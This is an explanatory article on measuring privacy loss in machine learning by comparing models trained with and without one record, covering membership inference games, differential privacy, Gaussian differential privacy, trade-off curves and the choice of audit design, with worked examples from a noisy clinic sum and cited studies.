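# Measuring privacy loss by comparing models trained with and without one record

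## The question: would the model look different without this record?

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The finished model can retain traces of those examples, and an outsider may be able to detect them just by querying it. In privacy research, the standard way to measure this is to compare the model with the one that the same training procedure would have produced without one of the examples. The privacy loss for that example is how well an observer can tell the two models apart.

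A hospital might train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, including one from a particular patient. Training with that X-ray produces model A, and training again without it produces model B. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) bases its audit of medical models on this comparison. An attack succeeds if an outsider who sees only predictions can reliably distinguish A from B. The outsider submits the patient's X-ray, gets back something like a 78% chance of pneumonia, and must infer from that number which model produced it. This is possible because models are often slightly more confident on examples from their own training set.

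The basic comparison removes one record, meaning one entry in the training data. If a patient has four X-rays in the data, each is a separate record, and the comparison removes only one.

### Training as a random draw

If the hospital trains twice on the same images, it will usually get two different models, because the weights start from random values, the examples are shuffled into batches, and some privacy-protecting methods add random noise on purpose. A difference between one model A and one model B therefore doesn't show that the missing X-ray had any effect, since two runs that both included it might differ just as much.

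A dataset determines a distribution over the models that training might produce, with some models likely and others unlikely. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper) treats the output of every randomised procedure as a distribution. The with-world is the distribution of models trained on the dataset with the record, and the without-world is the distribution when that record is removed. If the two distributions are identical, the finished model carries no information about whether the record was there. If they do not overlap at all, the model is enough to tell for certain, and real cases fall between these extremes.

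Knolle and colleagues estimated such distributions by training 200 models for each of their seven clinical datasets. Each model was trained on a random subset of the patients, so about half the models had trained on any given record. They compared the confidence values for that record between models trained with it and models trained without it. The other patients also varied from model to model, so the comparison averages over many possible cohorts. For a small number of patients, the two groups of models separated almost perfectly. The usual average over all records was close to random guessing on the same datasets, which is a good reason to measure privacy loss for each record separately.

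### A guessing game with a hidden bit

To turn "how well can an observer tell" into something measurable, researchers describe a game between a challenger, who trains the models, and an adversary, who guesses. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, give several versions, which differ in what stays fixed from round to round. The version closest to the hospital's two models fixes both the record and the rest of the dataset:

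1. The challenger trains one model on the dataset without the record and another on the dataset with the record added, using fresh randomness each time.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. The result is a hidden bit b, where b = 1 selects the model trained with the record and b = 0 the model trained without it.
3. The adversary receives the record and access to the selected model, and guesses b.

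A strategy for playing this game is called a membership inference attack. It takes a model and a record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. Two rates describe how well it does over many rounds. The true positive rate is how often it answers "member" when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate is how often it answers "member" when the record was not. Neither rate means much alone, because an attack that always answers "member" has a true positive rate of 100% without learning anything from the model, and its false positive rate is also 100%.

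Ye and colleagues define a model's true leakage about a record as how distinguishable the model is from one trained on the same dataset without that record. The privacy loss is the adversary's success at telling b = 0 from b = 1 over repeated rounds of the game.

This makes the loss measurable, but the measurement depends on what the adversary knows. A poorly informed adversary may fail against a model that leaks badly. Ye and colleagues note that an adversary may or may not know the population the data came from, the training algorithm, and the other records in the training set. An adversary who knows all the other records can retrain the model without the target and compare the two models. They consider this leave-one-out attack the most powerful in principle.

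The score can also be too high. In their example, all the members are red and all the non-members are blue, so the adversary can win by looking at the record, without using the model. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) prevent this in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Their version of the game uses one model per round, and a coin flip determines whether the record comes from the training set or is drawn fresh from the same population. Without the model, the record is equally likely under either result of the flip, so any advantage the adversary gains must come from the model.

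### The limit that differential privacy sets

A game of this kind scores one adversary on the records and datasets that someone chose to test. Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure itself, and it covers every record and every dataset at once. It starts from pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ by the addition or removal of one record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set T of possible models,

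Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

For any set of models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the neighbouring dataset, plus δ. Either dataset can be D, so the limit holds in both directions. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1.

The link to the game comes from a particular choice of T. Let T be all the models for which some adversary would answer "member". If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is that adversary's true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an adversary who wrongly says "member" in 1% of without-world rounds can rightly say it in at most about 2.7% of with-world rounds. Background knowledge and computing power do not help, because the inequality holds for every T. Sarwate,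 Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, present the whole definition in this form, as a limit on the errors of a hypothesis test that must hold simultaneously for all neighbouring pairs. (The curve that connects the two error rates belongs to the next section.)

If δ is too large, a procedure can satisfy the definition and still expose somebody every time it runs. One such procedure picks one of n records at random and publishes it. Any given person has only a 1/n chance of exposure, so the output distributions of two neighbouring datasets differ very little. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues use nearly this example in their original 2006 paper to explain why they limit the ratio of the probabilities and not just the difference. Sarwate and colleagues note that the procedure satisfies the definition once δ reaches 1/n, which is why people who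 report an ε usually pair it with a δ far smaller than 1/n.

Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary. The 2006 paper and Sarwate and colleagues call two datasets neighbours when one record has been replaced by another, so both have the same size. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with a given ε under add-or-remove (and δ = 0) is only guaranteed to satisfy 2ε under replacement. Comparing two reported values of ε therefore requires knowing which convention each uses.

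### Why the baseline is the model without the record

Another way to ask about privacy, and the first that many people would think of, is to ask how much an observer learns about the patient by using the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) discusses a strict version of this, known in statistics as the Dalenius desideratum. It requires that a model reveal nothing about a person that was not already known without it, a standard no useful model can meet.

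The standard example, from the journal version of Dwork and colleagues' paper, is a smoker called Alice. An observer who knows that Alice smokes reads a study that finds a strong correlation between smoking and lung disease, and concludes that she is at high risk. The observer has learned something Alice may have wanted to keep private. But the study would have found the same correlation without her, and the observer would have drawn the same conclusion, so none of this counts as privacy loss from her record under the with/without comparison. Shokri and colleagues add that such a correlation holds for the whole population, including people whose data nobody collected, so the maker of a model that generalises cannot protect anyone from it by handling the training data differently. The maker can, however, affect the extra risk a person takes on by letting their data into the training set.

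Whether a model appears to leak private data can depend on the baseline. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the health records of 228,508 patients to continue a partial medical history. They took 300 training patients with a diagnosis of depression, prompted the model with just enough of each history to single the patient out, left out the diagnosis, and sampled continuations. At the checkpoint with the best validation loss, 16.4% of the continuations included depression, compared with 16.8% for 300 patients with the same diagnosis whom the model had never trained on. The difference was indistinguishable from zero. The 16.4% could look like a leak on its own, but the model was reproducing common patterns of illness. Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge that such short prompts make for a weak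 test, so the result does not rule out memorisation. The comparison also only approximates removing the patients' records, because the held-out patients are different people and nobody retrained the model without the original 300.

A second experiment ruled out ordinary prediction. The team trained a matching model on histories that each ended in a random label, A or B, which nothing in the history could predict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, label recovery scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones. The small excess for training patients can only have come from their own records. A deliberately overfitted model, trained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 on its training patients, so the test could detect strong memorisation.

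*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to protect membership even though the adversary already holds the record. Membership can itself be the secret, for example when everyone in the dataset has a rare disease. Membership inference is also the simplest meaningful attack, so its success is an early sign of worse problems, such as an outsider extracting the training data. However, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk, especially where the training data contain no names.

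The disagreement is mostly about which model people have in mind. Knolle and colleagues point to a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Finding out that someone was in its training data would reveal that they have cancer. For a model trained on the general population, the same discovery may be harmless. Privacy loss measures how detectable the record is, but the harm depends on what being in the dataset reveals about the person. A later section covers a further dispute, over whether people should be content with a guarantee that still lets others infer Alice's risk of lung disease.

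### Where the comparison came from

The definition came before the attacks on machine-learning models. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues considered a trusted server that answers statistical queries about a sensitive database. They required that changing one entry shift the log probability of any sequence of answers by at most ε. Their definition had no δ, and they called it "ε-indistinguishability"; the name "differential privacy" came later.

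Two years later, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed what could happen without such a limit. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, they tested whether a given person's DNA was present in a sample pooled from many people. At each of some 500,000 points where human genomes commonly vary, they checked whether the person's genotype was closer to the mixture or to a reference population of similar ancestry, which stands in for the world without the person's record. A single point gives almost no information, but by combining them the method identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. This meant that medical genome studies, which published pooled frequencies on the assumption that pooling hid the participants, could expose them. According to Gaucher and colleagues, Sankararaman and others recast the problem in 2009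 as a hypothesis test between "in" and "out", and researchers still treat it that way.

Nobody can write down the two distributions by hand for a large neural network. Shokri and colleagues instead trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using similar data and recording which records went into each one. They then trained a second model on the shadow models' outputs to recognize when a record had been in the training data. The attack was tested on classifiers that commercial cloud services had trained on 10,000 retail records. Its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, while random guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy exceeded 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas.

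Shokri and colleagues had already linked the leakage to overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues quantified the link for an adversary that says "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. If the model is right on 99% of its training records and 89% of new ones, the adversary has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 89%. The difference, which they call the membership advantage, is ten percentage points, the same as the generalisation gap between training and test accuracy. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training procedure that adds secret examples tied to each record, so that anyone with the key can determine membership from a model that otherwise generalises normally. A small generalisation gap therefore does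 not prove that the privacy loss is small. The same paper shows that ε-differential privacy, the 2006 definition, limits the membership advantage to at most e^ε − 1. Since the advantage can never exceed 1, this bound is informative only for ε below about 0.69.

By the time Ye and colleagues wrote, there were many attacks, and their success rates had become hard to compare. One analysis attributed that success to overfitting alone, another to the memorisation of unusually hard examples. Ye and colleagues argued that the attacks had been evaluated in different games, which randomised different things, and so had measured different kinds of leakage. They defined the leakage an attack should measure using indistinguishability, taken from differential privacy. They also asked auditors to specify the game and report the true positive rate at each false positive rate instead of a single accuracy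 figure.

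## How to express the difference as a number

An adversary in the guessing game who answers "member" more often catches more members, but also names more records that were never in the data. A single success rate can't capture this tradeoff. Researchers therefore use several measures of how much models trained with the record differ from those trained without it, and these measures sometimes give different results about which of two procedures leaks more. An example small enough to work out by hand shows why.

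A clinic holds one number between 0 and 1 for each patient. It publishes the sum of these numbers after adding random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target's value is 1, and the adversary knows everyone else's values, which add up to 40. The published figure therefore comes from a normal distribution centred on 40 in the without-world and on 41 in the with-world. Let x be the published figure minus 40. The adversary sees x and must decide whether it came from the distribution centred on 0 or the one centred on 1. A trained model is also a single draw from one of two distributions, so the same reasoning applies to models, although these figures do not.

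### The likelihood-ratio test

We can decide by calculating how much more likely the observed x is with the record than without it. The two bell curves have heights proportional to e^(−(x−1)²/2) with the record and e^(−x²/2) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, e^(x − 1/2), whose natural logarithm is x − 1/2. If the clinic publishes 41.8, then x is 1.8 and the ratio is e^1.3, so the figure is about 3.7 times as likely with the record as without it. At x = 0.5, the figure is equally likely either way. Papers on privacy often call the log-likelihood ratio the "privacy loss random variable" because it changes from one release to the next.

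The likelihood-ratio test returns "member" whenever the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold h. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test with the same false positive rate has a higher true positive rate. Suppose a rival test has the same false positive rate. The ratio is at least h for outputs where only the likelihood-ratio test returns "member", and at most h for outputs where only the rival does. Because the false positive rates are equal, these two groups of outputs have the same total probability, c, in the without-world. In the with-world, the first group therefore has a probability of at least h·c and the second at most h·c, so the rival's true positive rate can't be higher.

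Many discrete outputs may share the same likelihood ratio. To hit a given false positive rate exactly, the adversary then has to toss a weighted coin for outputs at the threshold. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, explains this step. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can calculate both likelihoods. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so real attacks approximate the ratio and may do worse than the theorem allows.

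### The trade-off curve

Moving the threshold up or down produces every best possible combination of the two error rates. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) collect these combinations in a function, the trade-off curve. For each false positive rate α, the curve gives the lowest miss rate (one minus the true positive rate) that any test can achieve.

For the noisy sum, a test that answers "member" when x exceeds t has a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Its miss rate is Φ(t − 1). Solving the first expression for t and putting the result into the second gives the curve:

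miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1).

| Answer "member" when x exceeds | False positive rate | True positive rate | True positives per false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 38.9% | 3.9 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.055% | 55 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. A cautious adversary finds few members but is right about most of those it names.

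An adversary who ignores x and answers "member" at random in a share α of the rounds will miss a share 1 − α of the members. Perfect privacy therefore gives a straight diagonal line, and real curves lie below it. The further below it a curve lies, the easier it is to tell the worlds apart. A curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, because the adversary can reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two corresponding tests.

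Processing the output further can't lower the curve, since the adversary could have done the same processing. David Blackwell proved the converse in 1950, and Dong and colleagues rely on it. If one pair of distributions has a curve on or below another pair's at every false positive rate, then some randomised procedure, applied identically in both worlds, converts the first pair into the second. The curve therefore fully describes how well an observer can distinguish two worlds, which a single number usually doesn't.

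### Using μ for a whole curve

In the clinic example, one parameter does describe the entire curve. Replace the shift of 1 by a general μ and the formula becomes

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the trade-off curve lies on or above G_μ. For a released number with Gaussian noise, μ is the most that one record can change the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One patient can change the clinic's sum by at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so μ = 1. Doubling the standard deviation would halve μ.

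The target, with a value of 1, is the worst case. A patient whose value is 0.2 shifts the bell curve by 0.2, and the best test guesses correctly just 54% of the time when the record is equally likely to have been included or left out. The procedure's μ is an upper limit for every record, but each record has its own curve, often much closer to the diagonal.

Dong and colleagues consider μ of 0.5 or less reasonably private, 1 borderline, and 3 basically not private, because at μ = 3 an adversary can keep both error rates to about 7%. At μ = 6, both can be about 0.1%. These labels are judgements, and anyone who disagrees can use the error rates to make their own.

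μ describes a curve exactly only if the curve has the Gaussian shape. For any other shape it is a bound, sometimes a loose one, and some procedures have no finite μ. For example, if some output can occur only when the record is present, an adversary can identify some members without any false accusations, which no Gaussian curve allows.

### Turning ε and δ into straight lines

As the previous section showed, under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, any test's true positive rate is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. Limits on the trade-off curve follow from this bound in three steps.

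1. Since the miss rate is one minus the true positive rate, it follows that miss rate ≥ 1 − δ − e^ε · (false positive rate).
2. The definition also covers the outputs for which the test answers "non-member", and it holds with the two worlds exchanged. So one minus the false positive rate is at most e^ε times the miss rate, plus δ.
3. Rearranging gives miss rate ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false positive rate).

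*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives essentially this derivation. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis, step 1 gives a steep line and step 3 gives a shallow one. The trade-off curve must stay on or above both lines. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the lines cross where both error rates are 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%.

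Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the limit on the true positive rate for δ = 0. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended this to positive δ and proved the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every test on every neighbouring pair stays within both lines. The lines are therefore an equivalent definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy in terms of errors.

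A smooth curve like the clinic's touches a different pair of lines for each ε, so the procedure satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) guarantees at once. To find the δ that goes with a given ε, look for the test with the largest value of (true positive rate) − e^ε · (false positive rate). That test answers "member" exactly when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds ε. Under a shift of μ the log-likelihood ratio is μx − μ²/2, so the threshold for x is ε/μ + μ/2. Inserting the two error rates at this threshold gives the formula in Dong and colleagues' paper:

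δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For the clinic's sum, δ is 0.38 at ε = 0, 0.13 at ε = 1 and 0.02 at ε = 2. It falls to 10^-5 when ε is about 4.4, which matches the value for μ = 1 in a table in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

The pair (4.4, 10^-5) alone gives a badly distorted picture. It allows a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 1%, when the actual rate is 9.2%. The guarantee is correct, but its lines lie far below most of the actual curve. Reporting several pairs, or μ where it fits, avoids most of this distortion (the section on bounding the loss in advance has more on reporting).

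### What ε implies for accuracy and for odds

Accuracy at even odds is one minus the average of the two error rates. To find the most that an (ε, δ) guarantee allows, add the two inequalities for the miss rate, written as Kairouz and colleagues write them:

(false positive rate) + e^ε · (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · (false positive rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ

The sum says that (1 + e^ε) times the two error rates together is at least 2(1 − δ). The average error is therefore at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With δ = 0, no adversary can be right more often than

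e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The cap on the adversary's accuracy is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the guarantee still holds, but it barely limits accuracy, because it allows an adversary to be wrong only about once in 3,000 rounds.

The cap also limits the membership advantage to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is tighter than Yeom and colleagues' limit of e^ε − 1. The new limit is 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and below 100 at every finite ε.

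The cap cannot be lowered without extra assumptions, because randomised response, an old survey technique, reaches it. It can give the true answer to "is this record in the data?" with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false answer otherwise. An adversary who trusts the answer will then be correct with exactly that probability.

Even odds are a convention of the game, however, and an outsider may start with a very different suspicion. Bayes' rule handles this in one multiplication:

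odds after seeing the output = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the likelihood ratio always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so no output can multiply or divide the odds by more than e^ε. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient is in the dataset (odds of 1 to 99). The output can raise this to at most 2.7% with ε = 1, and to at most 96.8% with ε = 8. Applying the same multiplication to a starting belief of 50% gives the accuracy cap again.

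The limit is a maximum, and a typical output may shift the odds far less. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* illustrates this by running randomised response twice on the same question. If ε = 1 for each answer and the true answer is yes, both answers are yes 53% of the time, and the odds of yes then rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. The answers contradict each other 39% of the time, which leaves the odds unchanged. In the remaining 7% of cases, both answers are wrong and the odds fall by a factor of 7.4, so the observer becomes more confident of something false.

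Gaussian noise has no such maximum. In the clinic example, an x of 4 multiplies the odds by 33, and a larger x multiplies them by more. But x reaches 4 in only about 0.13% of with-world releases. In about 31% of them, x is below 0.5, and the published sum is then evidence against the target's presence even though the target is in it.

### Other summaries, and what they leave out

**Total variation distance** is the largest gap that any test can achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. This is the membership advantage of the best possible adversary. In the clinic example, the best threshold is x = 0.5, which gives a gap of 69.1 − 30.9 = 38.3 percentage points (computed before rounding). The best accuracy at even odds is half the sum of 100% and the gap, or 69.1%. For general μ, this accuracy is Φ(μ/2). Total variation describes only one point on the curve, usually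 one with many false positives, so it doesn't show what an adversary can do if they want to be nearly certain.

**The true positive rate at a low false positive rate** describes that adversary. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for it over balanced accuracy, the average success on equal numbers of members and non-members. In the paper's example, a common attack that looks only at how well the model fits the record had a balanced accuracy of 60% on a classifier of small photographs. The paper still calls the attack "practically useless at inferring membership", because its success came from recognising non-members. A drawback of the measure is that somebody has to choose the false positive rate, and the choice affects the result. For the clinic's sum, true positives outnumber false ones by 9 to 1 at a rate of 1%, and by 55 to 1 at a rate of 0.001%.

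**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average log-likelihood ratio over outputs from the with-world. In the clinic example, the log-likelihood ratio is x − 1/2 and x averages 1 in the with-world, so the KL divergence is 0.5. With noise of standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood ratio follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². KL is only the mean of this distribution, so it doesn't show the rare outputs that shift the odds most. It also depends on the direction of the comparison, since averaging over the without-world can give a very different number.

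**Rényi divergence** is a family of numbers with an adjustable order α greater than 1 (this α is unrelated to the false positive rate). With P for the with-world and Q for the without-world, it is

D_α = log( average over Q of (P/Q)^α ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to outputs with large likelihood ratios, and as α goes to infinity the divergence approaches the largest possible log-likelihood ratio, which ε bounds when δ = 0. In *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) explain the orders as a progression from averages to the maximum. For a Gaussian shift of μ, the divergence is αμ²/2.

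Rényi divergence is popular because it is easy to add up over the many steps of a training run, but it doesn't directly measure how successful an adversary would be. Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues say in *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) that it lacks an operational interpretation, so they derive conversions from it to (ε, δ) and to error rates.

Comparing Rényi divergences at every order above 1 can still give the wrong answer about which pair of distributions is easier to tell apart. Dong and colleagues compare randomised response at a given ε with a Gaussian shift of the same size. Every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large for the Gaussian pair, but with both parameters set to 1, the best adversary is right 73.1% of the time against randomised response and 69.1% of the time against the Gaussian noise.

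**Hockey-stick divergence**, named for the shape of the function that defines it, is the δ from the earlier formula. For a given ε, it is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) over all sets of outputs S. At ε = 0 it equals total variation. Its values at every ε, in both directions, determine the entire trade-off curve, while a single value gives only one pair of lines that bound the curve.

The probability that the log-likelihood ratio exceeds ε can be several times δ, but people often treat the two as equal, as van Dijk and Nguyen do. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* points out that this reading is false. For the clinic's sum at ε = 1, δ is 0.13, but the log-likelihood ratio exceeds 1 in 31% of with-world releases. At ε = 4.4, the probability is about five times δ.

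Sarwate and colleagues give a formula that shows why. An output whose log-likelihood ratio L is above ε adds only a fraction 1 − e^(ε − L) of its probability to δ. That fraction is almost zero when L is just above ε, and it is one when L is infinite because the output could never have occurred without the record. The value of δ does limit the chance of such an infinite ratio. With Gaussian noise that chance is zero, so describing δ as the probability of a "catastrophic failure" doesn't fit the clinic's sum either.

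The probability that the log-likelihood ratio exceeds ε, which people often take δ to be, is a poor measure of privacy loss because it can rise when part of the output is deleted, even though the adversary can't learn more from less output. In the census paper's example of two randomised answers, with ε = 1 for each answer, the log-likelihood ratio of the pair exceeds 0.5 with probability 53% when the truth is yes. If the second answer is discarded, the probability rises to 73%, although the observer has strictly less information.

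There is no fixed conversion between all these numbers. Kulynych and Honkela looked for the μ that gives the same ratio of true to false positive rates as a given ε (with δ = 0). For ε = 1, μ is 0.40 at a false positive rate of 1%, but 0.23 at 0.001%. They recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule.

### How an accuracy near 50% can hide certain identifications

In an example adapted from *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics*, a hospital with 1,000 records picks 10 at random and publishes them in full. Each patient's record has a 1% chance of being published. The best membership test classifies a patient as a member if their record is published and as a non-member otherwise. It detects 1% of members and never misclassifies a non-member, so its accuracy is (1% + 100%)/2 = 50.5% when members and non-members are equally likely. That is barely better than guessing, even though each publication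 identifies ten people with certainty.

Accuracy is low because it averages the 1% of cases in which the adversary knows everything with the 99% in which it learns almost nothing. Averaging over records can also hide how exposed some of them are, as it did for Knolle and colleagues' medical models.

Here are the three procedures side by side, each with the summaries calculated for one record:

| | Clinic's noisy sum (μ = 1) | Randomised response (ε = 1) | Publishing 10 of 1,000 records |
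|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at even odds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 50.5% |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 9.2% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| True positive rate at 0.001% false positives | 0.055% | 0.0027% | 1.0% |
| KL divergence, averaged over the with-world | 0.50 | 0.46 | infinite |
| Smallest ε at δ = 10^-5 | 4.4 | 1.0 | none |

Publishing the records looks safest of the three when judged by accuracy. It still looks safest at a false positive rate of 1%, the kind of threshold people recommend to address the shortcomings of accuracy. It becomes clearly the worst only at much lower rates. The KL divergence is infinite because some outputs are impossible without the record, but it would be just 0.01 if averaged over outputs produced without the record.

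Measured attacks show the same conflict. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports a loss-based attack on models trained on news articles, tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. At a strict threshold, the attack's advantage was only 1.2 percentage points, but 93% of the records it labeled as members were members. At a loose threshold, the advantage rose to 22 points, but only 59% of the records labeled as members were members. Anyone ranking the two settings by advantage would pick the loose one as the greater threat, although its 59% is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

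Precision is the share of records named as members that really are members. It depends on how common members are among the candidates, which neither error rate measures. At a 1% false positive rate, the clinic's test has a precision of 90% if half the candidates are members, 51% if a tenth are, and 8.5% if one in a hundred is.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) applied this correction to published attacks. It counted an attack as reliable if its precision was at least 95% when 10% of the candidates were members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset passed. By Bayes' rule, passing requires a true positive rate at least 171 times the false positive rate. No attack can reach that ratio under a guarantee with δ = 0 and ε below about 5.1. The clinic's sum allows it, but only at false positive rates below one in ten million,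 where the adversary would hardly ever name anyone as a member.

An attack can have high precision even if it identifies very few members. One attack in the review had 100% precision on a dataset of handwritten digits but identified only one member. To tell whether this was a harmless fluke or a record that the model always exposes, researchers can retrain the model and check whether the attack identifies the same record again.

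## Choosing what is held fixed and what the observer sees

An error rate is an average over many rounds of the guessing game, so something has to change between rounds. It may be the record in question, the rest of the training data, or the random numbers that training uses. Two audits that change different things can produce very different true positive rates for the same training procedure, and both can be right. The result also depends on what the observer knows about the other records and how much of the model they see.

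### Four versions of the game

Ye and colleagues describe four versions. In each, the adversary receives a model and a record and must guess the result of a fair coin flip.

In the game for an average model and record, the challenger starts each round by drawing a new training set from the population and training a new model on it. The challenger then picks one record at random from that training set and draws another from the population. The coin flip determines which of the two records the adversary receives along with the model. This is essentially Yeom and colleagues' game. The score averages over datasets, models and records, so it measures how much the procedure leaks about a typical record.

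In the game for a fixed model, the challenger trains one model and uses it in every round. Only the record changes, and the coin determines whether it comes from the training set or the population. The score measures how well an observer can use the model to distinguish its training records, taken together, from other records like them.

In the game for a fixed record, the challenger chooses one record in advance and uses it in every round. Each round, the challenger draws a new set of other records, trains one model on that set and another on the same set plus the fixed record, and flips a coin to decide which model the adversary gets. The score is the leakage about the fixed record, averaged over the datasets it might have belonged to.

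In the game for a fixed record and dataset, the other records stay the same too, and only the random numbers used in training change. This is the hospital's comparison between model A and model B.

| Game | What changes each round | What the adversary must tell apart | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model and record | Dataset, training randomness, record | A member from a non-member | The procedure's leakage about a typical record |
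| Fixed model | Record | A member from a non-member | How differently one model treats its training records as a group |
| Fixed record | Other records, training randomness | A model trained with the record from one trained without it | Leakage about this record in a typical dataset |
| Fixed record and dataset | Training randomness | A model trained with the record from one trained without it | Leakage about this record in this dataset |

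Only the last two games involve training with and without a given record. In the other two, the member and the non-member are different records, and a model's output can differ between them for reasons other than whether it trained on them. For example, it may give a confident prediction for a sharp X-ray it was not trained on and an uncertain one for a blurred X-ray it was trained on. Such differences cancel out on average if both records come from the same population, so the score still gives some information about the group, but little about any one patient.

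Differential privacy covers the worst case, which none of these games measures with an ordinary record. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy games, distinguishes between an adversary who knows the two neighbouring datasets and one who chooses them. A game with the first adversary measures the risk to an individual, and a game with the second measures the worst case. To get closer to the worst case, auditors replace the ordinary record and dataset in the last game with ones designed to leak as much as possible.

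Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, compared the last two games on the same records. They trained Synthpop, a program that generates synthetic data, on 1,000 census records. For each record they computed the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random model trained with the record than to a random model trained without it (0.5 is chance). Of the records with an AUC above 0.8 in the dataset actually used, 94% had an AUC of 0.8 or below when the other records were redrawn every round. A record that is unusual in one sample may have close neighbours in another, and redrawing the data averages over both cases.

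The 94% overstates how much the two games usually differ. Over all 1,000 records, the root mean square difference between the two estimates was about 0.07, and averaging always pulls extreme values toward the middle. But the purpose of an audit is to find those extreme records. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 photographs, the share missed was 40%. Guépin and colleagues suspect that an unusual record is more likely to remain unusual in large datasets, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

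The fixed-record game remains popular because it requires much less computation. The same set of models can be used to test every record, as with Knolle and colleagues' 200 models per dataset. If the dataset is fixed, each record needs its own batch of models trained without it, which meant 500 models per record in the Synthpop experiment. A reasonable compromise would be to screen all records with the fixed-record game and then retrain for the most exposed ones, although, judging by the 94% figure, the screening threshold would probably have to be low.

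### What can be said of one released model

Distinguishability is a relation between two distributions, and a released model is a single draw from one of them. The common phrase "the privacy loss of a trained model" is therefore puzzling if taken literally, much like the question of whether a single toss of a coin was fair.

If a game fixes both the model and the record, then whether the record was in the training data is also fixed, and an adversary with the right answer written into its code will always win. Salem and colleagues therefore require that whatever a game holds fixed must not determine the correct guess. Values such as ε and μ describe the training procedure, so saying that a model has them means only that a procedure with those values produced it.

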